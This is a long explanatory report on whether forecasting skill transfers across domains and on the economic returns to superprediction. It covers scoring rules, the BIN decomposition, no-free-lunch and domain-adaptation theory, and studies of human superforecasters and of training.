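# Whether predictive accuracy transfers across domains, and the economic returns to superprediction

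## What predictive accuracy and transfer mean, and where the question comes from

Predictive accuracy is how close a forecaster's stated probabilities are to what later happens. The forecaster may be a person, a statistical model or an AI system. A domain is a class of questions that share causes, data and vocabulary, such as elections, weather or share prices. Transfer occurs when improvement in one domain causes improvement in another. The amount of transfer affects how much a more capable AI system could earn, because a gain in accuracy that carries over to other domains is also valuable there if people act on the forecasts.

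The question took this form in 2022, in posts by DragonGod on LessWrong, a discussion forum focused on AI and rationality. DragonGod wanted to know how much extra intelligence helps in practice, took predictive accuracy as one measurable part of intelligence, and argued from a model of an insurance seller that each further step in accuracy earns far less than the one before. A reader objected that a much smarter agent would use its advantage to find new bets, on which it could go from 50% confidence to 99%, rather than to earn slightly more from bets it already makes. DragonGod replied that the model covered a single domain, admitted not having looked at accuracy across domains, and asked whether any theory or evidence suggests that accuracy generalises. The only possible evidence raised in the exchange, and only tentatively, was Gato, a single network that DeepMind had trained on games,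 image captions and robot control. The participants did not agree on whether it supported or undermined the idea that accuracy generalises.

DragonGod's *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (2022) explains why it matters whether predictive accuracy transfers across domains, by contrasting two pictures of general intelligence. If general intelligence is compact, a single kind of algorithm predicts well in any domain, and learning one domain helps with the rest. If it is an ensemble, it consists of many narrow predictors and a way to make or choose among them, and a forecaster has to learn each domain separately. DragonGod leaned towards the ensemble, without much confidence, and expected investment in intelligence to bring much lower returns in that case.

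A commenter on the post thought the contrast was too simple. They argued that a mind that builds special-purpose predictors as needed can improve how it builds them, which makes all its later predictors better, and that even a compact mind that learns chess picks up facts about chess positions that are no use in Go. DragonGod answered that getting better at building predictors mostly means learning new domains faster, rather than becoming more accurate in domains already learned. Another commenter asked why an AI that can run many copies in parallel shouldn't just learn every domain. Perhaps it could, and it would then be accurate everywhere without any transfer, but the resources needed would grow with the number of domains.

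### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will raise its interest rate next month. One outcome can't prove that forecast right or wrong, since an 80% chance is consistent with either result. A scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a number, and averaging these scores over many questions lets us distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

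The Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the bank raises its rate, the forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

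The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Let p be the real chance of the event and q the probability that the forecaster states. The average score over many such events is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the second term on the right disappears only when q equals p. A rule that used the plain gap would reward exaggeration: a forecaster who believes in 80% would expect an average gap of 0.32 by saying 80% and only 0.20 by saying 100%.

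The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The same 80% forecast receives a penalty of −log₂ 0.8, about 0.32 bits, if the bank raises its rate, and −log₂ 0.2, about 2.32 bits, if it doesn't. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of one bit either way. This rule also rewards honest forecasts, but it penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that then fails to happen raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the logarithmic score from 6.6 bits to 10. At 100%, the logarithmic score is infinite. Two forecasters can therefore change places in a ranking when the rule changes, particularly on questions about rare events.

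### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

A good average score depends on two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the ability to state probabilities that match how often events happen. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

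Suppose three people forecast rain for the same hundred days, and it rains on thirty of them. Ann says 30% every day. She is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, meaning she doesn't separate wet days from dry ones, and she scores 0.21. Bella says 90% on twenty of the days, and it rains on eighteen of those; she says 15% on the other eighty, and it rains on twelve. She is as well calibrated as Ann but can tell wet days from dry ones, and she scores 0.12. Carl sorts the days exactly as Bella does but always says 100% or 0%, and he scores 0.14. Ann's 0.21 is the score for knowing only how often it rains. Discrimination lowers Bella's and Carl's scores by 0.09, and overconfidence raises Carl's by 0.02.

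A raw hit rate would miss some of this. If a forecast counts as right when it puts more than half the probability on what happened, Bella and Carl both get 86 days out of 100. Ann gets 70 without any skill at telling rainy days from dry ones, and a forecaster just like her would get 99 in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred. A hit rate can't be interpreted without knowing how hard the questions were. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* with a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise. He proposes comparing forecasters with each other, and including some groups whose ability is familiar so that readers can tell what a given rank means.

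Difficulty affects Brier scores too. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander compares skilled humans with a forecaster who says 50% to everything, which earns a score of 0.25. Prediction markets were better by 0.04 on an older set of sports questions, and professional forecasters were better by 0.13 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the questions were mostly geopolitical. Their average scores were therefore roughly 0.21 and 0.12. The gap may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a difference in skill, because sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches even, whereas many geopolitical questions have an almost certain answer. Any comparison of one person's scores in politics and football has to account for this.

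### Accuracy in nines

DragonGod measured accuracy by something like the negative logarithm of the error rate, so going from 90% to 99% is as big a step as going from 99% to 99.9%. Engineers count machine reliability in "nines" in the same way. For a well-calibrated forecaster who is equally confident on every question, the measures compare as follows.

| Share of questions right | Nines | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
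|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 90% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 2 | 0.0099 | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 bits |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% (the second nine) lowers the Brier score by about 0.08, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% (the third) lowers it by only 0.009. Any claim about diminishing returns to accuracy therefore depends partly on the measure used. In the LessWrong discussion *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, a contributor counted in bits and observed that returns seem to shrink along the series 50%, 75%, 87.5% and to grow along 6.25%, 12.5%, 25%, 50%. (Strictly, these are two measures, since each step in the first series halves the chance of being wrong and each step in the second doubles the chance of being right.) The same discussion includes a case in which extra nines keep their value. A plan of ten steps, each 99% reliable,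 succeeds about nine times in ten if the errors are independent. At 99.9% per step, a plan of about a hundred steps succeeds equally often.

Another reply to DragonGod used item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that fits an S-shaped curve to the chance that a person of given ability answers a given question correctly. The curve for a harder question starts to climb as the curve for an easy one flattens near the top, so while accuracy on one question rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, accuracy on another may rise from 0.1% to 10%. On this view, we should ask how many questions are still near the bottom of their curves. This is a fair correction to an argument about a single question, but it assumes that one ability underlies accuracy on all the questions, which is in dispute when they come from different domains.

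Nines are also useful only in some cases. If the real chance of an event is 70%, even the best possible forecaster can be right only 70% of the time, which is about half a nine.

### Avoidable error and the transfer coefficient

That limit is the irreducible error, which is the error the best possible forecaster would still make with the information available. In the formula for the average Brier score it is the term p(1 − p), where p now stands for the best probability anyone could reach from that information. The other term, (q − p)², is the avoidable error, the amount by which a forecaster's error exceeds the irreducible error. The irreducible error depends on the information available. The best possible forecast of an election is worse six months ahead than on the eve of the vote, and a campaign's private polls may lower the irreducible error for those who can see them.

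Transfer requires that improvement or training in one domain, the source, cause a gain in another, the target. Doing well in both isn't enough, because an analyst who is good at politics and economics may simply be an able person, and a new AI model that beats its predecessor at both may have learned each from its own data. The cleanest test is to take two similar forecasters, train one of them in the source domain only, and then compare the two in the target domain.

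The transfer coefficient gives the size of the effect. It is a convenient ratio and not a standard statistic:

transfer coefficient = (share of avoidable error removed in the target) ÷ (share removed in the source)

Suppose training lowers a forecaster's Brier score in the source domain from 0.20 to 0.18, and the lowest achievable score there is 0.10. The training removed 0.02 of the 0.10 avoidable error, or 20%. In the target domain, the score falls from 0.15 to 0.14 and the lowest achievable score is 0.05, so the training removed 0.01 of the 0.10 avoidable error, or 10%. The coefficient is 10% ÷ 20% = 0.5. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the training removed the same share of avoidable error in both domains, 0 that it had no effect in the target domain, and a negative value that it made forecasts there worse.

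Hardly anyone knows the floor on forecasting error. A mathematician can calculate it for games of chance, but not for elections or wars. Alexander thinks it should be uncontroversial that the limit of forecasting performance lies above present performance, since even the best human has bad days, and below perfection, since one could always ask about quantum events. He can only estimate where it lies between the two, by analogy with past advances. Researchers can assume a floor of zero, substitute the score of the best forecasters known, or report the raw change in score on a fixed set of questions.

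These choices change the coefficient, which was 0.5 in the example. If both floors are set to zero, the shares become 10% and 6.7%, and the coefficient is 0.67. If the floors are instead set to the scores of the best human team, say 0.12 in the source domain and 0.11 in the target, both shares are 25% and the coefficient is 1. The sign is more robust. As long as training helped in the source domain and the assumed floors are below the starting scores, a gain in the target always gives a positive coefficient. An experiment can therefore show that transfer exists even if the floors are unknown, but any claim about how much transfer there is depends on an assumption about them.

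Establishing even the sign of the effect takes many questions, because a single forecast can score 0.04 or 0.64 depending on the outcome, while the drop in the target domain was 0.01. If the difference between the trained and untrained forecasters' scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 400 independent questions to reduce the standard error to 0.005, which is just small enough to distinguish a drop of 0.01 from luck.

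### Superprediction

"Superprediction" has no settled definition. DragonGod used it for an AI's ability to predict accurately in every domain, or as accurately as the available information and the randomness of events allow. That means zero avoidable error everywhere, which nobody could check without knowing the error floor in every domain. The rest of this report uses a more modest definition, which is accuracy clearly above that of the best human forecasters in many domains, including some on which the system had no training. Testing this requires only human forecasters to compare against and a record of the training data.

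Alexander proposed the term "ultraforecasting" for much the same thing, because "superforecaster" was already in use. A superforecaster is a person whom tournament results identify as among the most accurate, and people now call AI systems superforecasters when they come close to that level. Ultraforecasting refers to the case in which AI systems keep improving until they are far better than the top humans, instead of levelling off at or slightly above them. It doesn't require success in unfamiliar domains, so a system that had studied every subject separately could qualify. Superprediction, as defined here, also requires a system to beat the best humans at something it was never trained to forecast.

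## Which parts of forecasting skill can carry over

A forecast takes several steps, and some of them are much the same whatever the subject. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament, and thousands of people took part through a research team called the Good Judgment Project. One of the questions, open from September 2011, was whether the European Union would grant Serbia candidate status by the end of that year. (It didn't.)

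A careful forecaster might begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The habit of looking for one applies in any domain, but deciding which events are similar and finding the figures depend on the domain. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the base rates that participants had to find, such as the number of African countries with dictators and the frequency of UN arms embargoes, and knowing one of these doesn't help with another.

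The next skill, gathering evidence, carries over in part. Searching patiently and distrusting any single source help everywhere, but a forecaster also has to know which officials and newspapers are worth following. Modelling causes depends almost entirely on knowledge of the domain. For example, candidate status needs the consent of every member government, so one that firmly objects can block it even if all the others are in favour. A forecaster could not learn that from studying hurricanes. A few causal lessons apply more widely, such as that institutions often miss their deadlines.

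The arithmetic of weighing evidence is the same in every domain. Suppose the base rate for success in joining the EU is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a favourable report is three times as likely if Serbia will succeed as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, which gives 3 to 4, or 43%. But estimating that factor of three takes some knowledge of how the EU works.

Turning a belief into a probability is perhaps the most general step in forecasting. Someone who has learned that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1, can use this on any question. But the right level of confidence depends on how good the evidence in a field usually is, so a forecaster who is well calibrated in one subject may be overconfident in another. Averaging forecasts is also a general method, but giving more weight to better forecasters requires knowing their past records, preferably in the same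 domain.

### General ability and domain-specific skill

A simple model describes this division:

accuracy in a domain = general ability × the domain's dependence on it + domain-specific skill + luck

Luck is random error in the score, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Suppose we measure accuracy in politics, accuracy in economics and general ability in standard deviations from the average, and the parts of the model are independent of each other. If the dependence of accuracy on general ability is 0.8 in politics and 0.5 in economics, the correlation between people's accuracy in the two domains is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose a course then raises accuracy in politics by 0.4 standard deviations. If it works by teaching how parliaments operate, it adds domain-specific skill and leaves accuracy in economics unchanged. If it works entirely through general ability, it raises that ability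 by 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and accuracy in economics rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The correlation before the course is 0.4 in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which result will occur.

Real abilities are probably messier than this. Numeracy, wide reading and willingness to change one's mind are distinct, and a domain may depend heavily on one and hardly at all on another.

### Common causes and transfer

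General ability may explain why someone forecasts both elections and exchange rates well, even if practising one doesn't improve the other. Similarly, height helps people succeed in both basketball and the high jump, but practising the high jump doesn't make them taller.

A study that gives the same people questions in two domains can show, at most, that they have some general ability. Following the best forecasters into a later season can rule out luck as the reason for their success, and if the later questions are about new subjects, it can also show that their ability is broad. It can't show that other people could acquire that ability through practice. The Good Judgment Project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters at the end of each year, so comparing them with everyone else means comparing different people, rather than the same people before and after practice.

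Randomly assigning forecasters to training or no training solves that problem. If the trained group then forecasts better, the training works on the kind of question tested, but this is evidence of transfer only if the training did not cover that domain. The same is true of fine-tuning experiments on AI systems.

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to a tutorial on general probabilistic reasoning rather than on a particular subject. It taught them to consider reference classes, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. The test questions ranged from bond yields to Ebola because IARPA wanted to measure what Satopää and colleagues call "the forecasting equivalent of fluid intelligence", with as little help as possible from specialised knowledge. A gain across such varied questions suggests that some general skill can be taught, but an average score doesn't show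 whether people improved slightly in every subject or greatly in a few.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues built the BIN model to find out what changes when forecasters get better. The model divides a gain in accuracy into less bias, more information and less noise. They explain these terms with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster states the probability of two heads. If the forecaster knows nothing about the flips, the best answer is 25%, which has an average Brier score of 0.19.

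A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time gives two heads a 36% chance, and this bias raises the average score to 0.20. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this information lowers the score to about 0.13. If the forecaster instead sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, the forecasts are still split evenly between 0% and 50% but have nothing to do with the outcome. This noise raises the score to 0.25. The informed and the noisy forecaster give the same spread of answers, so they can be told apart only by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes of many rounds.

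The full model gives every event a hidden value Z\*, the sum of all relevant signals, past and future. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Z is the forecaster's own reading of the signals. Both variables follow normal distributions, Z\* has a variance of 1, and the three components are

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

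Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. The model assumes forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about either, they would correct for it, and nobody could estimate it from their forecasts.

The model compares two groups of forecasters and estimates how much of the difference in their Brier scores comes from each component. This estimate depends on the order in which we change the components, because heavy noise can hide good information. Satopää and colleagues therefore averaged over all six orders. Each comparison used forecasts made 30 days before the outcome, on 87 to 191 questions. They arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about a fifth of the time.

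| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams, untrained and trained | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained people, alone and in teams | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained people, alone and in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
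| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The percentages are reductions relative to the first group's Brier score, as estimated with the BIN model. Noise reduction contributes most in every row. It accounts for almost nine tenths of the estimated gain from training individuals, even though the tutorial was designed to correct biases, and about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals. The superforecasters also had more information, with a level of 0.60 compared with 0.32, but this improved their scores less than the reduction in noise did. They differed from the untrained individuals to begin with and also worked in teams with each other, so their advantage isn't the effect of any one treatment.

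Noise reduction is likely to transfer more readily than information, because information is specific to a subject. Following British politics closely doesn't help someone predict sea ice. Much of the noise probably enters at steps that every forecast shares, such as turning a vague hunch into a number. The BIN model also counts overconfidence as noise, so a forecaster who learns to avoid extreme probabilities will seem less noisy, and should benefit in any domain where they had been overconfident. Averaging forecasts can remove noise without any knowledge of the subject. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averages improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

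This is an inference, because the tournament analysis pools all subjects and doesn't track noise from one domain to another. Some noise also comes from a lack of domain knowledge. The noisy forecaster in the coin game didn't know which toss mattered, and a newcomer to a field often doesn't know which news matters. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might include systematic errors that their model leaves out, but they doubt that this explains the results, based on their tests on simulated data.

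Correcting a bias in one domain could even do harm in another. In the tournament, most groups expected too much change, and the remedy was to give lower probabilities of change. The same habit would make forecasts worse in a domain where people already underestimate change.

This may matter for AI forecasters, which can improve differently from people. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions with known outcomes and tested it on 965 others. Five training runs, each with a different scoring rule as the reward, lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. According to the BIN model, reduced bias lowered the score by 3.7% to 6.6% of its original value, and increased information lowered it by 1.3% to 3.7%. The effect of noise ranged from lowering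 the score by 2.6% to raising it by 1.6%, and two of the five rules made the forecasts noisier.

Only 27% of the training questions had the answer "yes", and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the original did. Part of what they learned may be that "yes" is uncommon in questions of this type, which would be a poor guide in a domain where it's common. The experiment can't settle this because the test questions covered the same mix of subjects as the training questions. Every version also received the same news summaries, which limited the advantage any of them could gain by finding more information.

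### Why there is no free lunch in theory

Some theoretical results seem to limit how general a forecaster can be. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen. He called this a no-free-lunch theorem.

A forecaster watches a light that is either on or off each day for nine days, then has to predict the tenth. Any nine-day record can be followed by the light being on or off. If all ten-day sequences are equally likely, the record doesn't help, and every rule is right half the time. Predicting the state that occurred most often does no better than predicting the one that occurred least often. Scientists usually test several methods on data they have set aside and keep the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*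 that keeping the one that does worst works equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Wolpert doesn't claim that the world is like this. His broader result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems have much in common. The researchers measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. Very few possible data sets can be produced by a program much shorter than the data itself, but real data sets tend to contain patterns that make this possible. Neural networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns. To test how general this bias is, the researchers gave image-recognition networks tables of data on subjects such as clicks and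 airline delays, arranged as if they were pictures. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases.

Wolpert replies to such arguments in his chapter. He points out that showing some problems are more likely than others doesn't justify an algorithm unless the likely problems are also the ones that suit it. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence of such a match, but it comes from data sets that people chose to collect, perhaps because they expected to find patterns in them. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the question for real domains.

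Their result isn't evidence of transfer, however. Each network learned from the same table on which it had to make predictions, so nothing learned from airline delays was used to predict clicks. The experiments therefore support only the half of DragonGod's idea of compact intelligence that concerns a single kind of algorithm.

### How badly a predictor can do in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, address transfer more directly. Their example is a spam filter that learned from one group of people's email and now has to work for a new user. A domain, in their theory, consists of a distribution of inputs (the emails that a user receives) and a rule that gives the right answers (which of them are spam). For any predictor from a given family, they prove that

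target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

where error is the share of yes-or-no answers that the predictor gets wrong. If we have to estimate the divergence from a sample, the bound includes a further allowance for sampling error.

Source error is how often the predictor is wrong in the domain where it learned. The divergence measures how much the two domains' inputs differ in ways that matter to this family of predictors. Two predictors in the family may disagree at different rates in the source and target domains, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair. Estimating the divergence requires example inputs but no answers, so one could do it before the new user had marked any messages as spam.

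The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the best joint predictor, the member of the family for which that sum is lowest. If λ is large, no predictor in the family does well in both domains, and we can't expect training in the source alone to produce a good one for the target.

Suppose a forecaster sees only headlines, and "talks are making progress" usually comes before a deal in trade disputes but rarely does in wars. If the headlines look identical in the two domains, the divergence is zero, but λ is large because any way of reading them fails in one domain or the other. Telling the forecaster which kind of negotiation it is makes λ small, because a predictor can now treat the two differently. But the family now also includes pairs of predictors that agree about every trade dispute and disagree about every war, so the divergence rises to its maximum and the bound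 is again useless. No bound should be informative here, because experience of trade disputes can't show which predictor in such a pair is right about wars.

The bound follows from three inequalities. A predictor's target error is at most the target error of the best joint predictor plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target domain. Their disagreement rate in the target domain exceeds their rate in the source domain by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate in the source domain is at most the sum of their source errors.

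Having some answers from the target domain makes the problem easier. If training puts weight α on errors in the target and 1 − α on errors in the source, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ × divergence + λ). Putting more weight on target data therefore reduces the effect of the difference between the domains, but it also increases random error if the target sample is small.

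The bound is only an upper limit on the target error, so lowering it doesn't guarantee a lower error. Suppose the source error is 10%, half the divergence is 15% and λ is 5%, so the target error can be at most 30%. If further training halves the source error, the bound drops to 25%. The actual target error could still rise from 12% to 20%, since both values are within their bounds. A gain in the source domain can therefore come with no gain in the target, or with a loss. A high bound doesn't rule out transfer either, because the actual error can be far below it. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no predictions, and other measures of error, such as the squared error used in the Brier score, lead to bounds of a different form.

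## What studies of human forecasters show

Researchers disagree about how general forecasting skill is in people. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, describes superforecasters as generalists who predict reliably across domains. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which presents an AI forecasting system, states that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others, but this claim is part of a review of earlier work and the paper doesn't test it. Both could be right, since superforecasters may do well on average across many subjects even if most of them are ordinary in some.

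### The superforecasters' lead

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched in 2011 as one of five academic teams in the IARPA tournament. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock 2016) puts the whole tournament at more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. A season lasted about nine months and had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Participants could revise their probabilities while a question was open, and their score for it was averaged over those days.

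The project won by a wide margin every year. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and combining everyone's forecasts with new algorithms. The wins are therefore weak evidence about individual skill.

The superforecasters' later record is more informative. If luck had helped them into the top 2%, they should have fallen back towards the average in the next season (regression to the mean). For example, if scores are normally distributed and people's scores in successive seasons have a correlation of 0.6, we would expect the top 2% to be about 2.4 standard deviations better than average in the first season but only about 1.5 better in the second. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic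 Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that for two years in a row the superforecasters did not fall back as expected, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics.

That is better than we would expect from stable ability alone, since some luck must have gone into the original ranking. This is probably because the project changed the superforecasters' circumstances as soon as it had picked them, by putting them in teams with each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of these teams were more likely than other participants to share news and ask each other questions. Mellers et al. conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and attribute their performance to cognitive ability and style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a richer environment.

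The breadth of the questions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because participants chose which ones to answer. Someone who understood Asian politics but not commodity prices could skip the commodity questions. The project's researchers compared each forecaster with others who had answered the same question, which corrects for choosing easy questions but not for choosing familiar subjects. In the third year, the project's training included advice to look for subjects in which the forecaster had an advantage. A good average over many topics may therefore hide large differences in accuracy between them.

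### Who forecasts well

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested which traits predicted accuracy in the project. Numeracy and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, predicted accuracy in all four years. A test of abstract pattern completion predicted it only in the first two years, and measures of motivation such as grit barely predicted it at all. Together with training and how often people updated their forecasts, these traits explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

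Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed more than 40 measures that researchers have used to identify good forecasters in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*. Past accuracy had roughly the strongest relationship with skill, and expertise, which includes degrees, publications and scores on tests of subject knowledge, had the weakest. Tetlock first described many of these measures of expertise in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

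For that book, Tetlock collected forecasts from professional political analysts and found that they were hardly more accurate inside their specialisms than outside them. In the previous section's model, domain-specific skill seemed to add little to general ability. But the questions may have been so hard that even specialists could remove little of the error. The domains were also similar, since an analyst forecasting events outside their own region was still a professional who followed world affairs, so the result doesn't imply that these analysts could forecast something as different as the weather.

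The Forecasting Proficiency Test measures abilities that forecasts on any subject might require. It takes an hour and combines cognitive tasks with a few real forecasting questions. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events, a correlation of about 0.87. Part of this comes from using people's answers to the forecasting questions to predict how well they forecast other events. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, reports that an earlier version of the whole test explained a little over 60% of the variance, while its cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%.

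Those tasks have no political or economic content. One tests whether people treat 9 in 100 as a bigger proportion than 1 in 10 because nine is a bigger number. Others involve continuing a pattern or revising a probability after new evidence. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after Himmelstein and his colleagues controlled for traditional measures of intelligence. So some abilities beyond subject knowledge do seem to help with forecasts on many subjects.

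The test is less good at identifying the very best forecasters. The top 20% of people who took it forecast about as well as known superforecasters, but a third of the superforecasters scored no higher than the 75th percentile, and the earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. The test also measures only people's current ability, so it can't show whether practising its puzzles would make someone better at forecasting elections.

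### An hour of training

Chang and colleagues also measured the effect of the project's randomly assigned training, which took at most an hour. In the first year, one version was the tutorial on probabilistic reasoning, and the other taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. The project later merged the two. The table gives average Brier scores on the doubled scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

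| Season and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14, with politics added | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15, with politics added | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year. (Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6% to 11%, but their own figure for the second year is 12%.)

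From the third year, the training included some political science, such as working out who holds power and what institutions normally do. The gains were smaller in those years, but the new material may not be the reason, because the questions and many of the participants had also changed. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Use of the probabilistic principles was associated with better scores, but use of the political ones generally was not. Using comparison classes, which are groups of similar past events, had the clearest association with accuracy.

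This fits the idea that general methods matter most, but forecasters didn't choose which boxes to tick at random. Post-mortems were associated with the worst scores, probably because people write them after a forecast has gone wrong. Similarly, people who are already good at forecasting may be more likely to use comparison classes.

Some of the benefit of training may also come from forecasting more often. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for the untrained. Because the score covers every day a question is open, someone who reacts promptly to news will beat an equally shrewd person who doesn't log in. Chang and colleagues estimated that more frequent forecasting accounted for a significant part of the training effect in the first and third years, but not in the other two. Both groups reported spending about four hours a week on the tournament,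 so training seems to have changed how people used their time rather than how much of it they spent.

The same data can be used to test whether practice helps, because untrained forecasters who returned for another season faced new questions and still received no training. If a season of forecasting taught something general, they should have beaten untrained newcomers. In the second year both groups scored 0.39, and in the third year the returning forecasters did worse, at 0.36 against 0.33. Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from experience alone. The comparison is somewhat biased against returning forecasters, because the project had promoted the top 2% to superforecaster teams, but this probably doesn't hide a large benefit. Participants' scores did improve within each season, but that may be partly because questions get easier to forecast as their deadlines approach.

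### Calibration training and far transfer

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, came closer to testing transfer directly. They gave people 11 sessions of practice at stating probabilities, with 200 judgements and detailed feedback in each. People improved a good deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgement and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern, so the limited transfer wasn't due to a lack of practice.

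One reason may be that the right correction differs between tasks. People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on very easy ones. Suppose someone learns from feedback that they are right only 75% of the time when they feel 90% sure, and starts saying 75% instead. On an easier task, where they are right 90% of the time when they feel 90% sure, saying 75% raises their expected Brier score by 0.15², or about 0.02. To stay calibrated on a new task, a person also has to judge how hard it is.

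Psychologists have studied this kind of problem much more widely as near and far transfer. Near transfer is a gain on tasks that resemble the practised one, and far transfer is a gain on tasks only loosely related to it. Much of the research concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In children aged 3 to 16, working-memory training has improved performance by about 0.46 standard deviations on similar tasks and 0.12 on loosely related ones, with smaller effects in better-designed studies.

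The choice of control group matters because a trained group may outperform a passive control group, which does nothing, only because its members expect to improve or got more attention. An active control group spends the same time on another activity. In *Near and far transfer in cognitive training*, Sala et al. (2019) pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses on working-memory training, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Far transfer was small or absent, and the estimate fell to zero after they controlled for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. In *Cognitive Training*, Fernand Gobet and Giovanni Sala conclude that far transfer is zero overall and that the type of training makes little or no difference.

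Not everyone accepts this. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyzes Sala and Gobet's own data on music lessons and finds a significant positive effect. It attributes their original null result to their leaving out near-transfer results for some comparisons but not for others. It is also unclear whether the usual active control groups capture placebo effects. In 42 experiments that used both active and passive control groups, the two performed about equally well, so either placebo effects are small in this field or the usual active controls fail to capture them.

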